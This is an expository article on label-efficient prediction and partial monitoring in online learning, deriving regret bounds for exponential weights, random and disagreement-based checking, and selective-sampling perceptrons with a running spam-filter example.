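# Partial monitoring and label-efficient prediction: learning when only some outputs are checked

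## Learning when only some decisions are checked

Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies algorithms that make decisions one after another and adjust as results come in. The standard theory assumes that the right answer arrives after every decision. Label-efficient prediction and partial monitoring drop this assumption. In label-efficient prediction, the algorithm receives the right answer only when it requests it, and each request counts against it. In partial monitoring, the algorithm receives a signal after each decision that may not reveal how good the decision was.

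Suppose a large organization's spam filter handles a million messages, and the staff have time to read ten thousand of them and record whether each is spam. The other 990,000 decisions also have consequences, but nobody finds out whether they were correct. Such shortages are common. Helmbold and Panizza, who introduced the label-efficient model in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (1997), observed that a computer can easily collect documents or speech recordings in bulk, but classifying them correctly often takes expensive human expertise.

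### Rounds, losses and regret

The theory divides the work into T rounds, here one per message. Each round has four steps:

1. An input arrives, together with the predictions of N experts. An expert is any source of predictions that the algorithm may follow, such as an older filter or a simple rule. The term never refers to a human reviewer.
2. The algorithm, known as the learner, makes its decision: spam or not spam.
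3. The learner incurs a loss, which is 0 if the decision was right and 1 if it was wrong. Each expert incurs a loss on its own prediction in the same way.
4. The learner may receive feedback. In the spam example it can send the message to a reviewer, the person or process that reveals the right answer. One such request is a check.

*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) uses essentially this protocol. As here, the loss counts whether or not the learner asks to see the answer. The number of checks over all T rounds is m, and the audit rate is ε = m/T, which is 1% in the example.

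The total loss is a poor measure of the learner by itself, because some sequences are harder to predict than others. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1995), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, explain the difficulty with a weather forecaster who hears several experts each morning, announces a forecast, and gets a score in the evening. If the weather may do anything at all, no method beats random guessing in the worst case. They therefore compare the forecaster with the best of the experts on the same days. The difference is the regret:

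regret = (learner's total loss) − (total loss of the best single expert in hindsight)

Take five messages and three experts, with 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail.

| Round | Right answer | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total loss | | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

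The learner made three errors and expert A made one, so the regret is 2. At least two of the experts were right in every round, so a learner that switched between them perfectly would have made no errors. But regret compares the learner with one expert for the whole run. This is a modest benchmark, because if all the available filters are bad, a learner with low regret is roughly as bad as the best of them.

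### What the learner gets to see

Full information, the most informative kind of feedback, reveals the loss of every action after each round. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of investment, where the next day's prices show how every stock did, including those the investor did not buy. Bandit feedback reveals only the loss of the action taken. A doctor, for example, sees how a patient responds to the chosen treatment but not how the patient would have responded to another. The learner then has to try actions that look inferior to learn about them. Seldin derives regret bounds for a standard algorithm of each kind, and the bandit bound is larger by a factor of √K, where K is the number of actions, so it is ten times as large with a hundred treatments.

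With yes-or-no answers and a loss of 0 or 1, this gap disappears, because a learner that finds out whether it was right also learns the right answer and can score every expert. Checking one message therefore tests all the older filters.

In the spam example, feedback is on request, meaning that the learner chooses in each round whether to request a check. How often checks happen is separate from how much each one reveals. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study a system that sends each prompt to one of several language models and can have only m of the T answers evaluated. An evaluation covers all the models' answers in one version of the problem and only the answer used in the other.

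In other systems, feedback depends on the decision itself. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, point out that users often never look at mail that a filter has marked as spam, so only the messages it lets through produce feedback. They also give the example of predicting reoffending. If the authorities keep a person in prison because of a prediction, nobody learns whether that person would have committed another crime. The problem is called "apple tasting" because one learns whether an apple is good only by eating it. Helmbold and Panizza note that an apple-tasting learner must sometimes make a decision that is probably wrong to obtain information, whereas a learner with a reviewer can make the decision it thinks best and request the information separately. Feedback can also be less informative than the loss. In a standard example of partial monitoring, a seller learns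 that a buyer refused a price but not what the buyer would have paid.

### Assumptions about the sequence

Guarantees also depend on where the right answers come from. Seldin illustrates random environments with weather, which does not react to the forecast, and adversarial environments with spam, whose senders change their messages to get past the filter. In the random case, the theory usually assumes that each round is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. In the adversarial case, it makes no statistical assumption, so a guarantee must hold for every possible sequence. Orabona (2019) stresses in *Online Learning* that regret remains a meaningful measure when the data are not independent draws of this kind.

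The assumption affects which algorithms work. The obvious method is to follow whichever expert has made the fewest errors so far. With full information and independent random rounds, its expected regret against the expert with the lowest error rate stays below a constant, however long the run. But suppose expert A errs in every odd round, expert B errs in every even round, and the learner follows A whenever they are tied. The learner follows A in round 1 and is wrong, switches to B in round 2 and is wrong again, and so on. After a million rounds, the learner has made a million errors, while each expert has made 500,000.

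In the realizable setting, at least one expert, or one rule in the class under consideration, is never wrong. In the agnostic setting, every expert may make mistakes, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best one. The realizable setting is far easier under full information. The learner discards every expert that has been wrong and predicts with the majority of the rest. Whenever the learner makes an error, at least half of the remaining experts are also wrong and get discarded, so a learner that starts with N experts makes at most log₂ N errors. With a hundred experts, it makes at most six, however long the run lasts. This holds even if an adversary chooses the messages, as long as one expert classifies all of them correctly.

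Perfect filters are rare, and in the agnostic setting the same rule would discard an excellent expert after one mistake, so the learner needs to penalize mistakes less severely.

### Exponential weights

The standard method is exponential weights, also known as Hedge. Each expert i starts with weight 1. In every round the learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. Once the losses are known, the learner updates each weight:

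new wᵢ = old wᵢ × e^(−η × loss of expert i)

The number η is the learning rate. An expert keeps its weight when it is right and loses a fixed fraction of it when it is wrong. The larger η is, the faster the learner drops experts that make mistakes.

For the five messages above, the theory's best setting is η = 1.33, so each error cuts an expert's weight to about 27% of its previous value. The learner starts with a one in three chance of following each expert. After B's error in round 1, the chances are 44% for A, 12% for B and 44% for C. C errs next, which raises A's chance to 65% just before A makes its only error. Adding up the chance of following a wrong expert in each round gives an expected loss of 2.20, and therefore an expected regret of 1.20. Both expectations are taken only over the learner's random choices.

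The general bound follows from watching the sum of the weights. When the learner is likely to be wrong, much of the weight lies on experts that are wrong, and the sum falls sharply. A large total loss for the learner thus implies a small final sum. But the sum can never be smaller than the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−η × its total loss). Putting the two facts together gives

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

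The first term is the price of starting with no idea which expert is best, and it falls as η rises. The second is the price of reacting too strongly to single rounds, and it grows with η. The total is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the two terms are equal and the bound becomes

expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

This is 1.66 for the five messages, a little above the 1.20 that the learner incurred. It is about 1,500 for a million messages and a hundred experts.

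This number is small relative to the length of the run. If the best filter makes 50,000 errors on the million messages, the learner's expected total is at most about 51,500. Because the bound grows as √T, a run a hundred times as long allows only ten times the regret, and the regret allowed per round falls to a tenth. It falls from about 15 extra errors per thousand messages over 10,000 rounds to 1.5 over a million and 0.15 over a hundred million. The learner's loss per round therefore approaches, or falls below, that of the best expert. Regret proportional to T would leave a permanent gap. Adding experts raises the bound only slowly, since their number enters through the logarithm. Going from a hundred experts to ten thousand raises it from about 1,500 to about 2,100.

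No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that even the constant is the best possible when N and T are both large. Random losses are enough to cause this much regret. If each expert's losses are fair coin flips, every learner expects to lose T/2, but the best of the N experts will, by chance, have lost about √(T ln N / 2) less.

### Estimating losses from a few checks

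All of this requires knowing the experts' losses in every round, but with an audit rate of 1% the learner sees them in only one round out of a hundred. It can still run the same algorithm if it replaces each loss with an estimate. The usual estimate, called importance weighting, is the observed loss divided by the probability of observing it, or 0 if the round was not checked.

Suppose an expert errs on a message, so its loss is 1, and the learner checks the message with probability 0.01. The learner records 1/0.01 = 100 if it checks and 0 if it doesn't. The average is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, which is the true loss. Neither recorded value equals the true loss, but the estimate is right on average for any sequence of messages because the only randomness is in the decision to check.

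The difficulty is the estimate's variance, which is 1/ε − 1 for a loss of 1. It is 9 at an audit rate of 10%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. For a filter that makes 50,000 errors in a million messages, independent random checks give an estimated total with a standard deviation of about 670 errors at an audit rate of 10%, 2,200 at 1% and 7,100 at 0.1%. The estimate's mean square is at most 1/ε, or 100 at an audit rate of 1%, because the estimate is zero most of the time. As Seldin points out, a quantity that can be as large as 1/ε might otherwise have a mean square near 1/ε², or 10,000.

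The algorithm uses the estimate in place of the loss. With η = 0.006, the learning rate for a million fully checked rounds, one observed error would multiply an expert's weight by e^(−0.6), nearly halving it. With full checking, an error reduces the weight by only about 0.6%. A good filter could therefore lose its influence because a few of its errors happened to fall on checked messages. Preventing this requires a lower η, which raises the term (ln N)/η in the regret bound.

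One of the two questions about any system of this kind is how fast regret grows as checks become fewer. When m of T decisions are checked at random, the regret bound is about √(T/m) times the bound for checking every decision. This factor is ten in the spam example. Other kinds of feedback lead to other rates.

The learner must also choose which rounds to check. Suppose one filter makes 50,000 errors and another 48,000, and they disagree on only 10,000 of the million messages. Checking a message on which they agree adds the same amount to both error totals, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Ten thousand random checks would cover only about a hundred of the disagreements, while checking only the messages on which the filters disagree would cover all 10,000 and show which filter is better. With a hundred filters, the disagreements may extend over most of the mail, which reduces this advantage.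 Castro and colleagues note that, in the worst case, any learner needs a number of checks proportional to T to keep its regret on the order of √T.

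## A fixed budget of random checks

The simplest safe way for a learner to choose which m of its T decisions to check is to toss a biased coin in every round and check when it lands on heads, because nobody can then tell in advance which rounds it will check. A fixed schedule, such as checking every hundredth message, is risky because an adversary who knows it can place all the difficult messages between checks.

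### When one expert is never wrong

Helmbold and Panizza analysed the realizable setting. They count a wrong prediction as a mistake only if the learner does not check it, because in some applications a learner that checks can wait for the answer before it acts. The number of wrong predictions therefore lies between the number of mistakes and the number of mistakes plus checks.

The candidates for the perfect expert are those that have been right in every checked round. If they all agree, their prediction must be correct, so the learner doesn't need to check it. A learner that checks whenever they disagree makes no mistakes in this sense, and each check eliminates at least one candidate. With 1,024 experts, it needs at most 1,023 checks, no matter how many rounds there are.

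An adversary can force the learner to use nearly all of its checks. It has one candidate predict 1 and the others 0, and repeats this until the learner checks. The adversary then makes the answer 0, which eliminates only one candidate. If there is some chance that the learner never checks, the adversary makes the right answer 1 instead, and a learner that follows the majority keeps making mistakes until the run ends. With a smaller budget, any bound on the mistakes must grow with T.

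Helmbold and Panizza measured this growth for learners that predict with the majority of the candidates, which they call "sensible". Let the learner make m checks on average, with m at most N/3. The adversary proceeds as follows:

1. It selects 3m experts and divides the run into 3m equal blocks, one for each of them.
2. In each block, the expert to whom the block belongs predicts 1 and all the others predict 0.
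3. Before the start, it picks one of the 3m experts at random to be the perfect one.

The right answer is then 0 everywhere except in the perfect expert's block. The learner can discover the exception only by checking in that block, and with m checks for 3m blocks the chance of this is at most 1/3. Otherwise it follows the majority and is wrong in all T/(3m) rounds of the block. This gives

expected mistakes ≥ (2/3) × T/(3m) = 2T/(9m)

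Random checks come within a logarithmic factor of this. The learner follows the majority and, whenever the candidates disagree, checks with probability p = m/T. Each time it is wrong and also checks, it eliminates at least half of the candidates. It makes on average 1/p − 1 unchecked errors before each such halving, and after log₂ N halvings only one candidate is left. Hence

expected mistakes ≤ (1/p − 1) × log₂ N = (T − m)(log₂ N)/m

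With a million rounds, 1,024 experts and 300 checks, the adversary has 900 blocks of about 1,111 rounds each and forces at least 741 mistakes. Random checks guarantee at most about 33,300 mistakes. Helmbold and Panizza narrow this 45-fold gap by checking more often when the candidates are evenly split. Both numbers are large given that 1,023 checks would have prevented every mistake. When one expert is perfect, a budget of about N checks prevents far more mistakes than a budget of N/3.

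In these bounds, m is the average number of checks. For a strict limit on checks, Helmbold and Panizza computed the best strategy by working backwards from the last round. Its probability of checking depends on how the candidates split and on how many candidates, rounds and checks are left. If the split is even, the learner always checks, since either answer eliminates half of the candidates.

The case of three experts and a single check can be worked out by hand. When two candidates agree and one dissents, with t rounds left, the best learner checks with probability 2/(t + 1). In a run of 100 rounds, this is 2% at the start and 18% when ten rounds remain. If the check shows that the dissenter was right, the learner has found the perfect expert. If the majority was right, two candidates remain and the learner can only guess whenever they disagree. The learner therefore does better to hold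 the check back, and the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is (T − 1)/3, or 33 in 100 rounds. Helmbold and Panizza proved more generally that, for a given number of experts and checks, the best achievable number of mistakes is proportional to T − m, the number of unchecked rounds.

### When every expert can be wrong

*Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) drops the assumption of a perfect expert. Every wrong decision now counts, whether or not the learner checks it. The paper's algorithm uses exponential weights and requests the right answer in each round with probability ε = m/T. If it requests the answer, it updates the weights with importance-weighted losses. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

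Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, derive the regret bound by tracking the total weight W, as in the full-information case. Let ℓ̂ᵢ be the importance-weighted estimate of expert i's loss in a round, and let pᵢ be expert i's share of W.

The weights start at a total of N, and the final sum is at least as large as the final weight of any single expert k. Therefore

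ln(final W / N) ≥ −η × (estimated total loss of k) − ln N

In each round, W changes by the factor Σᵢ pᵢ e^(−ηℓ̂ᵢ). Two elementary inequalities, e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 and ln(1 + x) ≤ x, then give

ln(new W / old W) ≤ −η Σᵢ pᵢℓ̂ᵢ + (η²/2) Σᵢ pᵢℓ̂ᵢ²

Adding this up over all rounds, combining it with the lower limit on the final W and dividing by η leads to

Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢℓ̂ᵢ − (estimated total loss of k) ≤ (ln N)/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢℓ̂ᵢ²

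The last step is to average over the coin tosses. The estimates are right on average, so the left side becomes the expected regret against expert k. The mean square of each estimate is at most 1/ε and the shares pᵢ add up to 1 in every round, so the double sum on the right is at most T/ε on average. The result is

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/(2ε)

The two terms are equal at η = √(2ε ln N / T), where the bound is smallest:

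expected regret ≤ √(2T ln N / ε) = T√(2 ln N / m)

For a million messages and a hundred filters, the regret bound is about 3,000 if the learner checks every message and about 30,000 if it checks 10,000, so checking a hundredth as many messages multiplies the bound by ten. With 10,000 checks, the learning rate is about 0.0003, and one observed error lowers a filter's weight by 3%.

When every message is checked, the standard full-information bound is about 1,500, half of the 3,000 given here. It is smaller because its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper estimate for quantities confined to a known range, and obtains ηT/8 where the proof above has ηT/2 at ε = 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality only in the checked rounds would also halve the bound for 10,000 checks, to about 15,200. The dependence on T and m would stay the same.

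Dividing the bound by T gives a bound on the excess loss per decision of √(2 ln N / m), which does not depend on T. With a hundred filters and 10,000 checks, the bound is about 30 extra errors per thousand messages, whether the organization handles a million messages or a hundred million. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people interviewed and hardly at all on the size of the country. The audit rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a system is supervised. Auditing one percent of a million decisions provides 10,000 checks, but auditing one percent of ten thousand provides only a hundred, which raises the bound to 303 extra errors per thousand.

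The same formula gives the number of checks needed for a given target. To guarantee at most ten extra errors per thousand messages with a hundred filters, the learner needs about 92,000 checks, and halving the target to five takes four times as many. The number of checks grows much more slowly with the number of filters, only doubling when the filters increase from a hundred to ten thousand.

These figures assume that one check scores every expert. If it reveals only the loss of the expert the learner followed, the worst-case regret is of order T√(N/m), which is nearly five times as large for a hundred experts. *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) considers a learner that can see the answer in every round but can consult only M of the N experts, and gives a regret bound of order √((N/M) T ln N). Consulting one expert in a hundred therefore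 multiplies the bound by ten, as does checking one round in a hundred.

The coin may land on heads more than m times, which matters if the budget is strict. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi deal with this by lowering ε slightly. To have at least a 99% chance of staying within 10,000 checks, the learner aims for about 9,650. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove a bound that holds with high probability and not only on average. It also grows as T/√m, but its constants are much larger. In the spam example, the bound with a 99% guarantee is about 238,000 extra errors, compared with 30,000 for the average.

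The algorithm also picks a new expert at random in every round, and an organization may not want to change its filter with every message. In a variant that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call "lazy", the learner keeps the same expert until the next check, so the number of changes never exceeds the number of checks. The bound on expected regret still holds if the sequence does not depend on the learner's choices.

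### Why no learner can avoid this loss

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also prove that no strategy can improve on T/√m in the worst case. In the proof for two experts, one always predicts 1 and the other always predicts 0. The right answers are tosses of a slightly biased coin, which lands on 1 with probability either 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ, and the learner does not know which. Following the wrong expert gives an expected loss per round that is 2δ higher than following the right one.

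Only the checked answers contain any information about the direction of the bias. Among m checked tosses, the number of ones has a standard deviation of about √m/2, while the bias shifts its average by δm. At δ = 1/(4√m) the shift is half a standard deviation, and any method of guessing the direction fails with a probability of at least 0.28. The expected regret is therefore at least

2δ × T × 0.28 = 0.14 T/√m

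With 10,000 checks, for instance, the coin lands on 1 with probability 50.25% or 49.75%. The learner has to tell an average of 5,025 ones from an average of 4,975 when chance alone moves the count by about 50. As a result, it makes at least 1,400 extra errors over a million rounds. The upper bound for two experts is about 11,800, roughly eight times the lower bound, and this ratio is the same for every T and m.

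To make the lower bound depend on the number of experts N, the proof uses log₂ N coins with unknown biases. In each round, one coin, picked at random, determines the answer. Each expert represents one combination of guesses about the biases, so ten coins correspond to 1,024 experts. A check gives information about only one coin, so each coin gets about m/log₂ N checks. The resulting lower bound is of order T√(log₂ N / m), which grows at the same rate as the upper bound.

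This result applies to the hardest sequences, when checks come after the decision. On easier sequences, Castro and colleagues use far fewer checks by focusing them on rounds where experts disagree. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) shows that a learner that gets the answer before it acts can improve on T/√m once the number of checks exceeds the order of T^(2/3).

### Choosing the number of checks when each has a price

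Often nobody fixes the budget in advance, but each check costs something. Let c be the price of a check, measured in wrong decisions, so that c = 1 means that a check costs as much as an error. The learner pays this price in addition to its prediction losses. The sum to minimize is

T√(2 ln N / m) + cm

The first term falls as m grows, and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

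m = (T² ln N / (2c²))^(1/3)

At this point the regret bound is exactly twice the cost of the checks. For a million rounds and a hundred experts, the results are:

| Price of a check | Checks | Audit rate | Regret bound | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61,300 | 6.1% | 12,300 | 6,100 | 18,400 |
| 1 | 13,200 | 1.3% | 26,400 | 13,200 | 39,600 |
| 10 | 2,800 | 0.3% | 56,900 | 28,400 | 85,300 |

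A tenfold increase in the price c raises the total by a factor of only about 2.2, because the learner makes fewer checks. These figures come from minimizing a bound on the regret, not the regret itself. With the sharper constant from Hoeffding's inequality, the best number of checks at c = 1 would be about 8,300, so the formula is more reliable for the order of magnitude than for the exact number.

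The total cost grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T when the answers are free. A run 1,000 times as long needs 100 times as many checks, so the fraction of items checked falls to a tenth of what it was. At c = 1, it would be worth checking 1.3 million out of a billion messages, or 0.13%. The same T^(2/3) growth is unavoidable in a related game where the learner can inspect an item only by giving up its prediction for that round.

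### How slowly the checks can grow

A run without a fixed end raises the question of how many checks are enough for the average regret to fall to zero eventually. For expected regret in runs of planned length, the formula √(2 ln N / m) implies that the number of checks m only has to grow without limit as the runs get longer, however slowly.

A stricter requirement, Hannan consistency, is that the average regret of a single endless run falls to zero with probability 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that, to meet it, the number of checks needs to grow only slightly faster than ln T. In the conference version, *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), a rate of (ln T)(ln ln T)² was enough. In their book, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi lower this to any rate faster than (ln T)(ln ln T).

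The method divides the run into stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds and restarts the algorithm in each. Each stretch has its own budget of checks, which must grow a little faster than the logarithm of the stretch's number. The regret per round then keeps shrinking, and the chance of a bad stretch falls fast enough that only finitely many occur. A run of T rounds has about log₂ T stretches, so the total budget grows a little faster than log T × log log T.

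The result concerns growth rates and gives little information about any particular run. With base-2 logarithms, log T × log log T is about 86 for a million rounds and 212 for a trillion. But with 86 checks and a hundred experts, the bound on expected regret is still 327 extra errors per thousand decisions.

### Sequences that need fewer checks

The bound T√(2 ln N / m) does not depend on how good the best expert is, because the term ηT/(2ε) in the derivation allows for a loss of 1 in every round. But a squared estimate is at most the estimate divided by ε, so the learner's expected total loss can replace T in this term. If the best of the hundred filters makes 50,000 errors in a million messages, a learner with 10,000 checks and η set to about 0.0013 has an expected total loss of at most about 57,300. This lowers the regret bound from about 30,000 to about 7,300. To choose this η, the learner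 needs a rough idea in advance of how many errors the best filter will make.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give the general form. If the best expert has a total loss of L*, the regret is at most of order

√(T L* ln(TN) / m) + T ln(TN) / m

When L* = 0, only the second term remains, and the regret falls as 1/m, as in Helmbold and Panizza's model. Cutting the number of checks by a factor of 100 then multiplies the bound by 100, although the bound starts much lower.

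An expert can also have large losses that hardly change from round to round. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, measure how much the best expert's losses vary by the quadratic variation Q*, the sum of their squared differences from their average. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of each expert's average loss and applies importance weighting only to the deviation from it. If the losses are steady, the deviations are small, and dividing them by ε adds little variance. The regret bound is of order √(Q* T ln N / m), with Q* replacing one factor of T.

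The gain is largest for graded losses. An expert that loses between 0.39 and 0.41 in each of a million rounds has a total loss of about 400,000 but a quadratic variation of at most 400. With yes-or-no losses, the gain over the bound for good experts is small. A filter that makes 50,000 errors in a million messages has a quadratic variation of 47,500, which is close to its total loss.

Mitra and Gopalan illustrate the improvement with a case in which both Q* and the number of checks are about √T. The standard bound is then of order T^(3/4), and theirs is of order √T, apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of experts. The constants are so large, however, that even with two experts their bound becomes smaller than the standard one only when a run reaches about 10¹⁶ rounds. The bound √(Q* T ln N / m) also requires εQ* to be at least 1458 N² ln(NT). In the spam example,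 this minimum is about 270 million, and εQ* is 475.

Their second algorithm works without this condition and has small constants. Its bound depends on Q, the quadratic variation summed over all the experts. For two filters with 50,000 and 48,000 errors, Q is about 93,000, and the bound with 10,000 checks is about 3,600, compared with 11,800 from the standard formula. With a hundred such filters, Q exceeds four million, so the standard bound is lower. Mitra and Gopalan proved that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on Q and m, but their upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about √N.

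Steady losses also help when each check adds to the loss. In that setting, Mitra and Gopalan obtain total regret of order (Q*T)^(1/3), up to logarithms, compared with T^(2/3) in general. If Q* is about √T, the regret grows only as √T, the same rate as when checks add nothing to the loss.

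## Checking when the prediction is uncertain

Random checks fall mostly on messages where nearly all the filters agree, and these checks reveal little about which filter is best. A learner can instead check more often when the filters disagree and less often when they agree. It is hard to decide how rarely the learner can check, because an adversary can place errors where checks are rare.

### Disagreement when one expert is perfect

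Castro and colleagues first solve the problem for the realizable setting. As before, the learner follows the majority of the candidates for the perfect expert. If a is the share of candidates in the minority, it checks with probability

q = −1/log₂ a

and skips the check if all candidates agree. The probability is 1 at an even split, 1/2 when a quarter of the candidates dissent, and 0.1 when one in 1,024 does.

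The formula is chosen to preserve the error bound for full checking, under which a learner with n candidates makes at most log₂ n further errors. If the majority is wrong, the learner makes one error, and a check would leave only a × n candidates, lowering the limit on further errors by log₂(1/a). The check happens with probability q, so the average reduction is q × log₂(1/a). The rule uses the smallest q that makes this reduction at least 1, enough to offset the error. If the majority is right, there is no error to offset. The expected number of errors therefore stays within log₂ N, as with full checking.

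Suppose that one of 1,024 candidates is the perfect expert and disagrees with all the others. The learner is wrong in every round until it checks, which takes an average of ten rounds, equal to log₂ 1,024. Checking every round would have shown that the majority was wrong after one error, but its worst-case guarantee is no better.

The learner saves the most checks when disagreements are brief. If a hundred of the 1,024 experts each dissent once and are wrong, it makes about ten checks, whereas a learner that checks every disagreement makes a hundred. A variant that randomizes its predictions when the vote is close halves the error bound to log₄ N, but it must check every round in which the minority holds at least a quarter of the candidates.

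### Disagreement when every expert can err

In the agnostic setting, the learner uses exponential weights with importance-weighted losses. Let x be the share of the total weight on experts that predict 1. The learner predicts 1 with probability x and checks with probability

q = 4x(1 − x) + η/3

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. For a million messages and a hundred filters, η is about 0.006. The learner then checks every message on which the weight is evenly split, 36% of those with a 90:10 split, 4% of those with a 99:1 split, and 0.2% of those on which all filters agree.

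Castro and colleagues prove that this learner has the same regret bound as one that checks everything, about 1,500 in this example. This is possible because the term ηT/8 in that bound is often larger than necessary. In a fully checked round, the proof has to allow for about (η/2) × x(1 − x), where x(1 − x) is the variance of the weighted vote. The standard bound replaces this variance with its largest possible value, 1/4, in every round, which overestimates it whenever the vote favors one side. Checking with probability q divides the observed losses by q and raises the amount to (η/2) × x(1 − x)/q. This is at most η/8 as long as q is at least 4x(1 − x). The calculation is accurate only when η is small compared with q, and the additional η/3 covers the cases where it is not.

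Suppose two filters make 50,000 and 48,000 errors on a million messages and disagree on 10,000 of the messages. The learner makes at most 10,000 checks on the disagreements and about 800 on the rest, and its expected regret is at most 590. This is far below the general bound for two experts with 10,000 random checks, which was 11,800.

### How many checks the disagreement rule needs

The learner cannot fix this number in advance, because it depends on how soon one expert gains most of the weight. Castro and colleagues bound it when the best expert's probability of error is at least Δ lower than every other expert's in each round.

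The best expert's estimated lead then grows by at least Δ per round on average. Since q is at least η/3, the variance of the estimate is at most 3/η per round, so after t rounds the random error in the lead is about √(3t/η). The lead exceeds this error once t is larger than about 1/(ηΔ²). From then on, the best expert has nearly all the weight, and the learner checks with probability at most 4η/3. Ignoring logarithms, the total number of checks is about 1/(ηΔ²) + ηT. With η proportional to 1/√T, this is of order √T/Δ², so a run a hundred times as long needs about ten times as many checks.

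The constants are so large that, with a hundred filters and a lead of ten percentage points, the explicit bound falls below T only in runs of more than about 160 million rounds. For the two filters above, Δ is 0.002 and √T/Δ² is 250 million, so the theorem guarantees no saving. The learner saves checks there only because the filters agree on most messages.

In the worst case, no rule can reduce the number of checks by more than a constant factor, because the lower bound of order T/√m still applies. For two experts, the constants in that bound imply that a rule must check at least 5.6% of the rounds. The proof uses nearly fair coin tosses, on which neither expert gains a decisive lead, so the disagreement rule keeps checking.

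Castro and colleagues also simulated two versions of a 50,000-round problem, 500 times each. Every input was a random number between 0 and 1, and the likelier answer was 1 for inputs above 0.5 and 0 for those below. Each of the 225 experts used a different threshold, and one of them had the correct one. At a distance of 0.1 from the correct threshold, the likelier answer was right 55% of the time in the noisier version and 66% in the other. Even the best expert was therefore wrong in 37.5% of rounds in the noisier version and 26% in the other.

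The learner's regret was slightly higher than with full checking and far below the guaranteed limit of 370. It made many fewer than 50,000 checks, and the fewest in the less noisy version. As the number of checks grew, regret per round fell about as fast as is theoretically possible for a learner that can freely choose which inputs to have labeled. Castro and colleagues observed this match but did not prove it. At these rates, ten times as many checks reduce regret per round by a factor of 10 in the noisier version and 32 in the less noisy one, compared with about 5 and 6 under full checking.

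### Margins in a text classifier

Many classifiers produce their own measure of uncertainty, and then the learner needs no experts. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, study linear classifiers, which represent a message as a vector x, for example of word counts, and give each word a weight. The margin is the weighted sum w·x. The learner predicts spam if the margin is positive and checks with probability

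b / (b + |margin|)

where b > 0 sets the overall level of checking. If a check reveals an error, the learner makes the standard correction of the perceptron, a classic learning algorithm. It adds x to w if the message was spam and subtracts x if it was legitimate. Otherwise, w stays the same.

Suppose the weights are 1 for "free", 2 for "prize" and −2 for "meeting", and b = 1. A message that contains "free" once and "meeting" once has a margin of −1, so the learner predicts that it is legitimate and checks it with probability 50%. If the check shows that the message is spam, the weights become 2, 2 and −1, and the message's margin rises to 1. A message with "free" and "prize" now has a margin of 4 instead of 3, so the learner checks it with probability 20% instead of 25%.

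The guarantee holds for any sequence and counts unchecked errors too. Suppose that some fixed weight vector u of length 1 classifies every message correctly with a margin of at least γ, and that no message vector is longer than X. With b = X²/2,

expected errors ≤ (X/γ)²

which is the classical bound for a perceptron that sees every answer. For X = 1 and γ = 0.1, it allows 100 errors, however long the run. If no u achieves this, the bound increases by 2L/γ, where L is the expected total amount by which u's margins fall short of γ on the messages that led to corrections.

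The proof follows the squared distance between w and a scaled-up copy of u. With a suitable scale, each checked error reduces the squared distance by at least 2(b + |margin|). The learner checks with probability b/(b + |margin|), so each error reduces it by at least 2b on average, whatever the margin. The learner seldom checks a confident error, but the reduction when it does is proportionally larger. In the example, the squared distance starts at 100 and 2b is 1, so the learner makes at most 100 errors on average.

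The theorem does not limit the number of checks, so the saving has to be measured by experiment. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tested the method on 40,000 Reuters news stories, with a separate yes-or-no task for each of the 50 most frequent topics. They measured accuracy by the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged stories that belong to the topic with the share of the topic's stories that the classifier flags. At seven audit rates between 29% and 72%, checking by margin did better than checking at random, and the advantage was largest at the low rates.

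They then tuned three versions to reach an F-measure of 0.65:

| Version | Share of stories checked |
|---|---|
| Perceptron with fixed b | about 60% |
| Perceptron that adjusts b during the run | about 74% |
| Second-order perceptron | about 9% |

The second-order perceptron, which also accounts for correlations between words, needed about 3,600 labels, compared with 24,000 for the basic version. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had no clear explanation for the size of the difference. The version that adjusts b needs no advance knowledge of the data, but it raises b after every correction. When message vectors have length 1, the probability that it checks a message never falls below a fixed level, which helps explain its high rate of checking.

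### Fewer checks when noise is low

A bound on the number of checks requires an assumption about how often difficult messages occur. In *Linear Classification and Selective Sampling Under Low Noise Conditions*, Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile assume that messages are drawn independently and that a message represented by a vector x of length 1 is spam with probability (1 + u·x)/2. When u·x is close to 0, the message is almost as likely to be spam as not. The low-noise condition limits the share of messages with |u·x| below s to at most a constant multiple of s^α. This is no restriction when α = 0, and such messages become rarer as α grows.

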